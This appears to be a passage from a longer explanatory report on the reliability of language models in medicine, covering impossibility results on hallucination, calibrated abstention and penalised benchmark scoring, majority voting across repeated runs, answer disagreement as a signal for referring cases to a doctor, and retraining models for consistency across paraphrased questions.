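3. If A answers "treatment 2 alone", make the rate slightly lower than 1/2, by too little to contradict the digits already given.
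4. If A gives any other answer, make the rate slightly higher than 1/2 in the same way.

In step 3, the second treatment is the slower one, so A has chosen wrongly. In step 4, "treatment 2 alone" becomes the only correct answer, and A has given a different one. The description can refer to itself because, as the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, programs can use their own text. Adding instructions that do nothing produces any number of further descriptions like this, and A fails on all of them.

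This recipe also limits how long a failing description needs to be. The description it produces contains the text of A and a fixed set of extra instructions. If A is N characters long, it therefore fails on some description of at most N + c characters, where c is the same for every A.

For a language model, however, N is very large. The parameters of Llama-3.3-70B take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. A million tokens of text take up about four megabytes, so the failing description would be about 35,000 times as long as a million-token text. Shorter failing descriptions may exist, but the recipe does not produce them.

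### Checking and explaining the answers

Occasional errors would matter less if the program could flag them, but Bastounis and colleagues prove that detecting the errors is strictly harder than solving the problems. In the dosing example, suppose a program recommends treatment 1 alone, and an infallible adviser, asked for a correct schedule, recommends treatment 2 alone. The program may still be right, because both schedules are correct if the rates are exactly equal. But no finite number of digits can confirm that they are.

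Random choices do not help either. Hansen (2026), one of the paper's authors, writes in the abstract of a talk that a system more than 50% sure "can rewrite itself to become 100% certain". For yes-or-no questions, this could work as follows. Suppose a program tosses coins as it runs and has a better than even chance of being right on every question. A second program works through all possible sequences of tosses, adding up separately the probabilities of those that end in "yes" and those that end in "no". One total eventually passes one half, and the second program gives that answer. The wrong answer always has a probability below one half, so the second program is always right.

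If no program is always right on a set of questions, then every program has no better than an even chance of being right on at least one of them. A doctor or a model can still be 90% sure of most diagnoses, because this result concerns only the worst cases.

The paper also proves that a program can answer some problems correctly without being able to give a correct logical explanation. For example, the second rate might be "1/2, unless a search finds a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic, in which case slightly more". Mathematicians expect no contradiction, so the rates should be equal and "treatment 1 alone" should be correct. But proving this requires proving that the axioms are consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency. A clinician who asks a model to explain its answer wants less than a proof, such as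 the findings that favour one drug for this patient.

### The "I don't know" function

The last of the paper's five results is more encouraging. A program that may abstain can accept every wording and never give a wrong answer. If it finds which rate is larger within a time limit, M, it gives the schedule. Otherwise, it answers "I don't know". The "I don't know" function determines, for each wording and each M, whether the program gives the schedule or abstains.

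Without the time limit, the program would calculate forever at a tie, and no program can sort all the wordings in advance into those it will solve and those it never will. A higher limit turns some abstentions into answers. The table shows this for a first rate of 1/2, with the limit expressed in digits for simplicity. Each calculated rate may be off by one unit in the last digit, so the program answers only if the calculated rates differ by more than two units in that digit. The last column gives the time a patient would lose on the slower treatment if the unit of time were a week.

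| Second rate | Limit of 2 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits | Time lost on the slower treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Treatment 2 | Treatment 2 | Treatment 2 | 2.3 days |
| 0.501 | I don't know | Treatment 2 | Treatment 2 | 40 minutes |
| 0.500001 | I don't know | I don't know | Treatment 2 | 2.4 seconds |
| exactly 0.5 | I don't know | I don't know | I don't know | none |

A program that never errs may not be useful, since a program that answers "I don't know" to everything never errs. The function's answer can also still depend on the wording. If someone described the rate 0.6 with a program so slow that it printed nothing before the time limit, the system would abstain on that wording and recommend treatment 2 for the other, although it would never recommend the wrong treatment.

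According to Bastounis and colleagues, a program that accepts all wordings and never errs must compute such an "I don't know" function, at least implicitly. Hansen now calls it an "indeterminacy function" and writes that no modern chatbot has one. Chatbots sometimes decline to answer, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in some of the glucose-meter runs, but its two definite answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. An "I don't know" function would guarantee that every answer the system did give was correct.

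### What the forced error would cost a patient

In the dosing example, the errors a program makes on the wordings it gets wrong are harmless. If the rates are a and a + d, the schedules differ by 1/a − 1/(a + d), which is about d/a² when d is small. When a is 1/2, that is 4d. A program that calculates eight digits can pick the wrong treatment only if the rates differ by at most two units in the eighth decimal place. If time is measured in weeks, the patient then loses less than a tenth of a second.

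The program can avoid these errors if the task is instead to find a schedule at most one minute longer than the shortest. It can then answer every wording correctly by calculating both rates to enough digits and choosing the one that looks larger. The original task forces errors only because it counts a millisecond's delay as a failure, just as it counts choosing a treatment that takes five times as long.

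Accepting near-ties does not remove the inconsistency. Two descriptions of the same rate may round differently, so the program may choose treatment 1 for one wording and treatment 2 for another. Better programming cannot fully prevent this. Suppose a program reads only approximate values of the rates, always chooses one treatment, and makes the same choice for every wording of the same rates. As the second rate rises from well below 1/2 to well above it, the choice should switch from treatment 1 to treatment 2. But at any rate, the program chooses after reading a finite number of digits, and slightly higher or lower rates could have produced the same digits. The program would have to make the same choice for all of those rates, so its choice cannot switch at any point.

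A program that always chooses, and never changes its choice with the wording, must therefore ignore the patient's rates. This conflict between choosing, consistency and responding to the patient is closer to the trade-off that people have in mind than the forced error is. It occurs only near the point where the choice switches, and a hospital can avoid it by standardizing the wording. If everyone must enter rates to two decimal places, the program can compare 0.50 with 0.50 exactly and apply a set rule for ties. Some inconsistency remains in the measurements, since one nurse may record 0.49 where another records 0.50.

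Clinical uncertainty usually comes instead from missing information about patients, which calculating more digits cannot supply. A trial might estimate the second rate at 0.5, with a margin of 0.1 either way. If the true rate is 0.4, the second treatment takes 2.5 weeks and the first takes two, so choosing the second adds three and a half days.

### From exact numbers to patients' notes

Rewording "SOB on exertion" as "gets breathless when she walks" has little in common with a program that computes a number while monitoring its reader's responses. *Two mathematical perspectives on AI hallucinations*, a LessWrong post that summarises the paradox, leaves open whether the results apply beyond mathematical problems. Many clinical questions, especially judgement calls, also lack the exact answer that the theorem requires.

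The theorem also applies only when the number of possible wordings is unlimited, but patients' notes have limited length. There are finitely many possible notes of up to 10,000 words. If each has a correct answer, a program that looked up the answers in a table would never be wrong. Nobody could build such a table, but it exists mathematically, so the theorem cannot rule out a flawless program for notes of ordinary length.

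The length bound implies that a program which is right on every description of up to L characters must be at least L − c characters long. A 10,000-word note takes up about 60 kilobytes, and Llama-3.3-70B is more than two million times larger, so the bound gives no reason to expect errors on notes of that length.

The theorem also doesn't establish how often errors occur in practice. A program that failed only on patients number 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would fail infinitely often, but on only nine of the first billion patients. Hansen writes that AI without the indeterminacy function "will always hallucinate". The theorem supports this only in the sense that such a system will be wrong infinitely often on a suitable set of problems. It doesn't show that the system will be wrong in every conversation or at any particular rate.

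The errors of current models have more ordinary causes than the paradox. *Two mathematical perspectives* compares the paradox with a statistical account from OpenAI, according to which a model trained to reproduce the patterns of text will make some false statements even if its training text contains none. Later training could reduce these errors, but the usual tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. This account fits the clinical evidence better. The cases in which models adopted a wrong answer because of a one-line hint, or changed their advice because of extra spaces, were short and did not depend on the hundredth digit of a number. A perfect "I don't know" function for arithmetic would also not catch a patient's weight that someone had entered incorrectly.

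### What a system that never errs must give up

Abstention can prevent errors, but Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* that no system can be accurate, be trusted and have human-level reasoning all at once. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, although it may abstain, and trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

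Panigrahy and Sharan's main proof concerns a system, A, that examines programs and judges whether they always finish running. A can certify a program, reject it, or answer "don't know". They construct a program, G, that takes as input another program, P, and a record of A examining P. G checks that the record is valid and ends with A certifying P. If so, G runs P on that same input and outputs something different from P's output. If not, G stops immediately.

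If A is accurate, G always finishes, because it only runs programs that A has correctly certified. Anyone who trusts A can use this argument to conclude that G always finishes. But A can never certify G. If it did, someone could give G its own text and the record of that certification, and G would have to run itself and output something different from its own output, which is impossible. A must therefore abstain on whether G always finishes, even though its users can work out the answer.

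The users' proof assumes that A is accurate and fails if that assumption is false. It doesn't require any special insight that the machine lacks. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from the contested argument of John Lucas and Roger Penrose that Gödel's theorem places human minds beyond any machine, and they acknowledge that human reasoning is limited and prone to error. Developers could train a new version of A to certify G, but the same construction would produce a new G that defeats the new version.

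The problem remains under somewhat looser definitions. In one variant, a system must determine whether one point in a network can be reached from another. For a network of size T, the system may need almost T steps to answer, even though a proof of fixed length exists. In another variant, the system gives probabilities, which may be off by as much as 0.25. Even then, the system always abstains on some program that provably finishes with a probability of at least 99%.

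Panigrahy and Sharan stress that these are worst cases. An accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and the three properties might be compatible under looser definitions that are still useful in practice.

Only the looser definitions fit medicine, because doctors rarely have a provably correct diagnosis and a hospital has no reason to assume that a system never errs. Under the strict definition, a system that outperformed every doctor on every patient would still lack human-level reasoning if it abstained on G. The result is more relevant to AI that checks medical software, because Panigrahy and Sharan extend it to whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful. Even there, the proof relies on a program that refers to its own checker. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that such references may become plausible as AI systems become more general,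 but an infusion pump's controller would not need to refer to its checker.

### Using the paradox to argue for abstention

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues from the paradox and two experimental findings that models need calibrated abstention. This means that a model declines whenever its chance of being right is too low, and that its estimate of that chance matches how often it is right. In one finding, training models to reason made them more likely to call software tools that were not available. In the other, models had to remove sensitive information from text, and small models deleted most of the text while a large one rewrote it.

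Ravikumar does not apply the theorem directly to current models, because they do not reason consistently in the sense it requires. The paper also distinguishes practical abstention from the "I don't know" function, which would allow no wrong answers. A model that answers only when it is at least 90% sure can still be wrong in up to a tenth of its answers, even if its confidence estimates are perfect.

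The paper mainly criticizes how benchmarks score models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses λ points and an abstention scores zero. A model with a chance p of being right expects p − λ(1 − p) points from answering, which is positive only when p is above λ/(1 + λ). If λ is 1, the model should answer only when p is above 50%, and if λ is 9, only when p is above 90%.

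Ravikumar used this rule to rescore published results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The models date from 2024, so the table illustrates the rule but doesn't show how well the best current models perform.

| Model | Attempted | Right | Wrong | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 90.8% | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
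| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.0% | 28.9% | 36.1% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 25.0% | 5.7% | 19.3% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| A system that never answers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o has the second-highest accuracy in the table, but it scores worst when a wrong answer loses a point. Claude 3 Sonnet, which attempted only a quarter of the questions, scores best of the four models when a wrong answer loses two points. A system that never answered would score higher than all four, because even o1-preview was right on only 47% of the questions it attempted. Such a system would be useless to a patient, so Ravikumar proposes reporting scores for a range of penalties, together with how often each model abstains.

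Training a model to reason better may make it worse at abstaining. Ravikumar cites work by Kirichenko and colleagues in which reasoning training reduced performance on abstention tests by 24% on average. That average comes from only two pairs of models, but it suggests a drawback of such training that a repeatability test would miss.

The paper goes too far in calling new benchmarks necessary to close the gap that the theorem identifies, because rewarding a model for declining to answer cannot give it an infallible "I don't know" function. The scoring rule also doesn't depend on the paradox. Ravikumar notes that C. K. Chow published the underlying threshold in 1970. The argument for abstention in medicine requires only that models are sometimes wrong and that some wrong answers do more harm than passing the case to a doctor.

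Ravikumar limits the proposal to questions with discrete answers. In a long treatment plan or a conversation, a model may have high confidence in the diagnosis and low confidence in the dose, and there is no agreed way to score a partial abstention. Abstention can also affect patients unequally. A model that is less accurate on medical questions in Swahili than in English should decline more often in Swahili, but Swahili speakers would then get fewer answers. Ravikumar recommends publishing each group's abstention rate and accuracy on attempted questions, to show whether the model declines because it is less competent or for some worse reason. The proposal depends on a usable estimate of the model's chance of being right, which disagreement between repeated answers might provide.

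## What agreement among repeated answers shows

A hospital can ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer, which makes the result more consistent. It can also treat disagreement among the answers as a warning and pass the case to a doctor. Both practices assume that a model is more likely to be right when its answers agree. This is usually true on average, but how much more likely depends heavily on the model and the question.

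### Taking a vote

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced voting as a way to make chain-of-thought answers more accurate. The method runs the model many times at a temperature above zero, ignores the reasoning, and returns the most common answer. With 40 runs per question, Google's PaLM model got 74.4% of a set of school mathematics problems right, compared with 56.5% for a single run at temperature zero. The method needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or option letters, so it doesn't directly suit free-text treatment plans.

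Whether a vote helps depends on how often a single answer is right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of five independent runs is right with probability p. The majority is right if at least three runs are:

P = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

This comes to 0.84 if p is 0.7 and 0.32 if p is 0.4. The table also covers a vote of 25 runs and the chance that two separate votes on the same question agree.

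| Runs per vote | Right, if one run is right 70% of the time | Two votes agree | Right, if one run is right 40% of the time | Two votes agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% | 40% | 52% |
| 5 | 84% | 73% | 32% | 57% |
| 25 | 98% | 97% | 15% | 74% |

Voting makes the answers to both questions more consistent, but on the harder question it settles on the wrong answer. Two single runs on that question would often contradict each other, while a second vote of 25 runs usually repeats the first vote's mistake.

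Wang, Wei and colleagues expected voting to work because faulty reasoning tends to lead to different wrong answers. If the 60% of wrong runs in the table split evenly among six wrong answers, and the software breaks ties at random, a vote of five runs is right about 60% of the time instead of 32%. Mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so errors can split this way. They can't when the choice is between admitting and discharging a patient, because there is only one wrong answer.

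Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, ran two small models 64 times on each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting among the answers lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. Average accuracy still rose, from 34% to 37% for the first model and from 27% to 31% for the second. The 57% and 66% make voting look more harmful than it was, because they include tiny losses, such as a fall from 2% to zero. But the largest losses were 47 and 46 percentage points, which can't be seen from the average.

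Giving more weight to the runs in which a model seems confident does not solve the problem. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested seven such schemes on eight models and five sets of questions, and none reliably beat a plain vote. Bahuguna's measurements of one model suggest a reason. A run that disagreed with the majority typically still gave its own answer letter a probability hundreds of millions of times higher than the next option's. As in the pneumonia example, the chain of thought had already determined the answer, so near-certainty at the last step gave no sign that other runs would reach different answers.

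### How often unanimous answers are wrong

*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested five small models on 200 MedQA questions, asking each question in five prompt styles at temperature zero. Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion parameters, gave the same answer in all five styles to 127 questions, and 77 of those answers were wrong. Its accuracy was 39% on those 127 questions and 40% by majority vote on all 200, so agreement across prompt styles did not make this model's answers more likely to be correct.

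Gemma 2 is a weak model, and its replies were limited to ten tokens, too few for a chain of thought. Hariprasad suggests that it may have acquired tendencies from the larger model used to train it, such as favoring certain option positions. A tendency of that kind would persist through any change in prompt style that kept the options in the same order.

In *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models*, D'Amario and colleagues (2026) tested six medical models on 91 specialist questions about hormone disorders in children. They ran each of the best four models ten times per question at each of three temperatures. The table shows the number of questions on which a model chose the same option in all ten runs.

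| Model | Accuracy at temperature 0 | All ten agree at temperature 0.3: right, wrong | All ten agree at temperature 1.0: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 35% | 14, 11 | 10, 4 |
| Diabetica-o1 | 33% | 5, 4 | 5, 3 |
| Diabetica-7B | 30% | 13, 16 | 3, 7 |
| Meditron3-8B | 33% | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |

At temperature 0.3, 31 of the 65 unanimous results were wrong. Agreement was still somewhat informative, because the models got only about a third of all the questions right. Raising the temperature made agreement a better guide to accuracy for HuatuoGPT-o1 and a worse one for Diabetica-7B. Results were similarly mixed in the repetition trials described earlier, where "sure" answers became more accurate on some exams and less accurate on others.

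Some of these errors may be judgement calls. An endocrinologist reviewed twelve of HuatuoGPT-o1's wrong answers, all from cases in which the model had also chosen its own explanation over the official one. The reviewer found the reasoning acceptable in three answers and factually incorrect statements in only two.

Stronger models less often give the same wrong answer every time, but the rate depends on the questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) sampled eight answers per question from Qwen3-8B on four sets of medical questions.

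| Question set | Questions with eight matching answers | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

When a model gives the same answer eight times, that answer has an 87% chance of being right on the licensing exam and a 21% chance on expert-level questions. A hospital cannot apply the exam figure to its own patients, especially those whose cases have already puzzled a specialist.

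Larger models can also agree on wrong answers. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people in a graduate course ran OpenAI models 50 times per question. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of the sets of runs, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of sets and was wrong in 36% of them. The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record which version of each model they used. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and a fixed prompt, and GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate.

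*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different sizes from the same families on trivia and school science questions. It counted an error as stable if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the answer at temperature zero. Errors that varied between runs were much rarer in larger models, but stable errors were about as common or slightly more common. This fits the earlier finding that larger models repeat a larger share of their errors on easy questions.

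Reasoning also makes errors more alike. Althoubi used Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning users can switch on or off without changing anything else about the model. If n runs are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, the chance that two wrong runs match is

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

If five runs are wrong, four giving "heart failure" and one "asthma", C is 12/20, or 0.6. Switching reasoning on raised C in all ten comparisons, typically by about 0.13. It also cut the share of questions on which fewer than half the runs were right from 37% to 14%. Reasoning should therefore lead to far fewer errors, though a vote is less likely to discard those that remain. Althoubi's questions covered mathematics, science and general knowledge, so the size of the effect on clinical cases is unknown.

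### Disagreement as a warning

Voting discards information about how divided the answers were. *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering* (Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that information is more useful than the vote itself. The study sampled ten answers per question from open-weight models and used entropy to measure disagreement.

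The researchers scored this warning signal with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer comes with more disagreement than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. It ranges from 0.5 for a signal no better than chance to 1 for a perfect one. The last column of the table shows how much accuracy rose when they kept only the half of the questions with the least disagreement.

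| Task | AUROC | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LongHealth (long patient records) | 0.73 | 10.2 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 0.69 | 10.3 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 0.58 | 4.9 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED (where emergency patients go next) | 0.56 | 4.3 |

Voting among the same ten answers changed accuracy by only 0.15 points, so for these models, ten runs were worthwhile only if someone acted on the disagreement among the answers.

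Agreement was the weakest signal of correctness on the task most like the decision about the pneumonia patient. On emergency cases, average agreement was 0.83 when the model was right and 0.79 when it was wrong, a gap too small to be of much use. One reason may be that the answer marked correct is presumably what happened to the patient, and another doctor could reasonably have chosen differently.

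When disagreement between runs predicts errors with an AUROC near 0.7, many errors can still show no disagreement. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 cases, and its runs are unanimous on 64 of those 80 and on 8 of the 20 it gets wrong. If each wrong answer is paired with each right one, the wrong one shows more disagreement in 48% of pairs and the two tie in 44%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.70. Referring the 28 divided cases to a doctor catches 12 of the 20 errors, and accuracy on the other 72 cases rises to 89%. The remaining eight errors are unanimous, as are the 64 right answers, so no stricter threshold can separate them.

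Tan and colleagues found that a disagreement measure had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between runs, but 0.36 to 0.54 for stable errors. The lower range follows almost directly from their definition of a stable error, which is one that shows no disagreement. Some right answers show a little disagreement, so the measure tends to rank right answers as more likely to be wrong than stable errors.

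More runs help detect errors that a model repeats in most runs but not all. A model that gives its usual answer in four runs out of five will give five identical answers about a third of the time, but ten identical answers only 11% of the time. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (2026), the correlation between the share of Gemini 3 Pro's runs that gave its most common answer and its accuracy rose from 0.35 with five runs to about 0.5 with fifteen. For GPT-4o, the correlation was not significant at any number of runs.

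Agreement can also mislead when a case departs from a familiar pattern. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) measured confidence by the agreement among a model's repeated answers to problems where the habitual answer is wrong. By this measure, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and the other leading models were overconfident, and smaller models were more so.

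### Whether consistent models make more mistakes

A model can repeat the same error, so agreement among its answers doesn't guarantee that they are correct. That doesn't mean consistency itself is harmful, but *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) comes closer to claiming that it is. The study tested ten frontier models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and concluded that the more self-consistent ones were more prone to known clinical mistakes.

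This measure of self-consistency has a model produce something with a required property, then judge in a separate request whether its output has that property. In one test, the model rewrites an exam question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question. The score is how often the two steps agree, corrected for chance. It doesn't compare repeated answers to the same question, so a model could score badly even if it answered every question identically a hundred times.

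Mancoridis and Hitzig compared these scores with how often each model reproduced mistakes from a physician-validated catalogue. After adjusting for MedQA accuracy, they found that a model with a score 0.1 higher had about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake. Within a single model, however, the medical concepts it handled more consistently were not significantly more prone to mistakes; the coefficient was 0.15, compared with 1.12 between models.

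The finding therefore rests on ten models that differ in many other ways, possibly including a tendency to approve. A model that readily approves its own work would score as self-consistent and might also accept triage advice that omits a warning sign. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency. The association also weakened substantially when they left out the test about correct answers with incomplete reasoning. Their result gives no reason to expect that making a particular model more consistent would make it less safe.

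Other comparisons between models conflict on whether more accurate models are also more consistent. *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics* (2026), a study of models that read electrocardiograms, found that the most accurate model was the least consistent between runs and the most consistent model was the least accurate. Wind and colleagues found the reverse in radiology.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested whether models' consistent answers depend on the reasons the models give for them. They ran six models ten times on each of 150 MedQA questions at a temperature of 0.7. Each model also listed the clinical concepts it gave as reasons for its answer, usually up to five. The researchers then deleted these concepts from the question one at a time and asked it again. On average, 23% of deletions changed the model's answer.

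Across the 900 model-question pairs, the score correlated negatively with answer consistency (−0.47). Bolla and colleagues conclude that a model that always gives the same answer may be relying on a stable shortcut rather than on the reasons it cites.

The correlation results partly from how the score is calculated. If the deletions had no effect, a model that gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time would still change its answer in 32% of cases when asked again (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so it would score 0.32. A model that never varies would score zero. Bolla and colleagues report no control in which they asked again without deleting anything. The last column of the table gives an estimate of what such a control would have shown, assuming two possible answers, the same consistency on every question, and a temperature of 0.7 throughout.

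| Model | Answer consistency | Score after deletions | Estimated score with nothing deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| OpenBioLLM | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

Chance could account for the entire score of each of the bottom three models. The estimates are rough, and probably too high where a model was much steadier on some questions than on others, but they are large enough that the correlation cannot be interpreted without accounting for chance. Running the models at temperature zero would not fully solve the problem, because when two answers are nearly tied, any change to the text, relevant or not, can change which one the model gives.

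Difficulty also distorts the comparison. A model answers an easy question consistently and can often still answer it when any one clue is removed, as in the deletion test by Afolabi and colleagues. Researchers could correct for chance by asking the unaltered question again and subtracting the changes in its answers from those seen after the alteration, as Gourabathina and colleagues did with patients' messages. They could then compare only questions of similar difficulty.

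Bolla and colleagues also found that different models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only about 9% of the concepts they cited. They read this as agreement without shared reasoning. However, repeated runs of a single model shared only 3% to 14% of their cited concepts, so the low overlap between models may just reflect how much the cited concepts vary from run to run.

### Sending doubtful cases to a doctor

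Agreement is more useful for deciding which cases need a doctor. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (2026) scored the similarity of five runs on each case, and left a case to the model only if the score was at least 0.90. The model kept 49% of the cases and got 98.9% of those right, with three errors. With ten runs per case, it kept 46% and made one error. Three errors in roughly 270 cases are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, so a hospital would want a much larger test before leaving half its cases to the model.

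The right threshold also depends on how the software measures similarity. At a threshold of 0.85, one program for comparing texts kept 63% of the cases and another kept 74%, with no gain in accuracy. A hospital that changed its text-comparison program would have to set the threshold again.

Wang, Wang and Yang also tried to separate the right unanimous answers from the wrong ones. They had the model search for evidence against its own answer and then answer again after considering that evidence. In one version of the test on MedQA, 12% of the wrong unanimous answers changed, compared with 3.6% of the right ones. Because 646 of the 746 unanimous answers were right, about 12 wrong answers and 23 right ones changed. A doctor who reviewed only the changed answers would find more false alarms than errors and would miss the other 88 wrong answers.

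The researchers did better by combining this challenge with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another. Their system then answered 55% of the unanimous questions, and 9% of those answers were wrong, down from 13.4%. They call the rule certified because it comes with a statistical guarantee that the error rate stays below a chosen limit, in this case 15%. The guarantee covers only the average error rate, and only for cases like those used to set the threshold, whereas the "I don't know" function would allow no wrong answers. When the researchers pooled two medical exams to set a single threshold, no threshold met any limit they tried.

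Eryılmaz and colleagues recommend using disagreement "as a triage filter, never as a certificate of correctness". This filter can help even with judgement calls that have no single correct answer. When GPT-o1's answers split three to two on whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer, the split was a good reason for a doctor to decide, whichever answer had the majority.

To learn how often the model is wrong when all runs agree, a hospital has to check a random sample of those cases against correct answers. If it checked 300 and found no errors, it could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1%. It would need to repeat the check whenever the model or the mix of patients changed.

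## Ways to make answers more consistent and what they cost

Setting the temperature to zero, fixing the order of the arithmetic and taking a vote among several answers make answers more repeatable without changing the model, but a reworded case can still get a different answer. Developers and hospitals can go further by retraining the model, limiting the answers it can give, using a fixed rule to make the decision, or supplying the relevant guideline with each question.

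### Training on paraphrases

A model can learn to give the same answer to two wordings of a question if its training includes many such pairs. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) applies this approach to MedGemma-4B, a small Google model that reads medical images and text. For one chest X-ray, the model gave "yes" a probability of 99.98% when asked "Is there pleural effusion?" but only 35% when asked "Is pleural fluid present?" Both questions ask whether there is fluid around the lung.

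Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a score called the loss. The researchers used a loss with two parts:

loss = ½ [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)] + λ [−log p(y) − log q(y)]

Here p and q are the model's yes-or-no probabilities for the two wordings, y is the correct answer, and λ is the weight of the accuracy part, which the researchers set to 1. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The consistency part is zero when p and q are identical. The accuracy part shrinks as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability under both wordings. For the two questions about fluid, the consistency part is 3.05. If the X-ray shows fluid, the accuracy part is 1.05, nearly all of it from the second wording.

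The researchers first trained the model with only the consistency part of the loss. It soon answered "yes" to every question about every X-ray, and its accuracy fell to chance. The consistency part doesn't measure whether answers are correct, so a model that always gives "yes" a probability of 99% has a loss of zero, the best possible. With the accuracy part added, the same model would have a loss of 9.2 on every X-ray where the answer is "no".

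Training with both parts on 500 pairs of wordings produced these results. The training questions came from the MIMIC-CXR collection, and the model had not trained on PadChest, a Spanish collection.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR: answers changed by rewording | 14.6% | 4.4% |
| MIMIC-CXR: accuracy | 84.2% | 82.3% |
| PadChest: answers changed by rewording | 13.6% | 7.8% |
| PadChest: accuracy | 66.4% | 69.4% |

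On the 158 MIMIC-CXR questions, rewording changed 16 fewer answers, and the model made three more errors. The loss of accuracy was not statistically significant, but with so few questions the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about ten percentage points to a gain of about six.

The starting figure of 14.6% may not be typical. The paper reports a rate of only 0.16% of pairs for the whole benchmark, and in one place it describes the evaluation pairs as ones on which the original model was nearly tied. Almost any retraining would reduce changes on pairs chosen that way, because the new model would be nearly tied on different pairs.

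Sadanandan and Behzadan also looked inside the model for the source of the changes and found a component that responds to whether a question asks if a finding is present or if it can be ruled out. The component was inactive for the first question about fluid and highly active for the second. Cancelling this difference undid 28% of the shift in the answer, compared with an average of 8% for randomly chosen components. Yet retraining the model's early layers, well before this component, made its answers more consistent than retraining the layers around the component did.

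"Is there a collapsed lung?" and "Can you rule out a collapsed lung?" call for opposite answers, so a hospital should test whether a retrained model can distinguish these two kinds of question.

The accuracy part also requires a correct answer for every training question, but the question of whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer doesn't have one. A developer who wanted consistent answers to that question would have to choose one, which would set treatment policy for every hospital that used the model.

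### Reinforcement learning and the range of answers

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the text of the successful attempts. G. and Henderson (2026) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* that a solution the model has already produced many times earns the same reward as a new one. Common solutions can therefore displace rare ones.

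Reinforcement learning makes answers more repeatable. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compared two small models before and after this training, using 256 answers to each question. The final answers varied less after training at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the original models almost never got right. On hard questions, the training often concentrated the model's answers on a wrong one, so the model repeated the same mistake more consistently. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also found that the range of answers narrowed across all questions, and even more on those the model had not yet solved.

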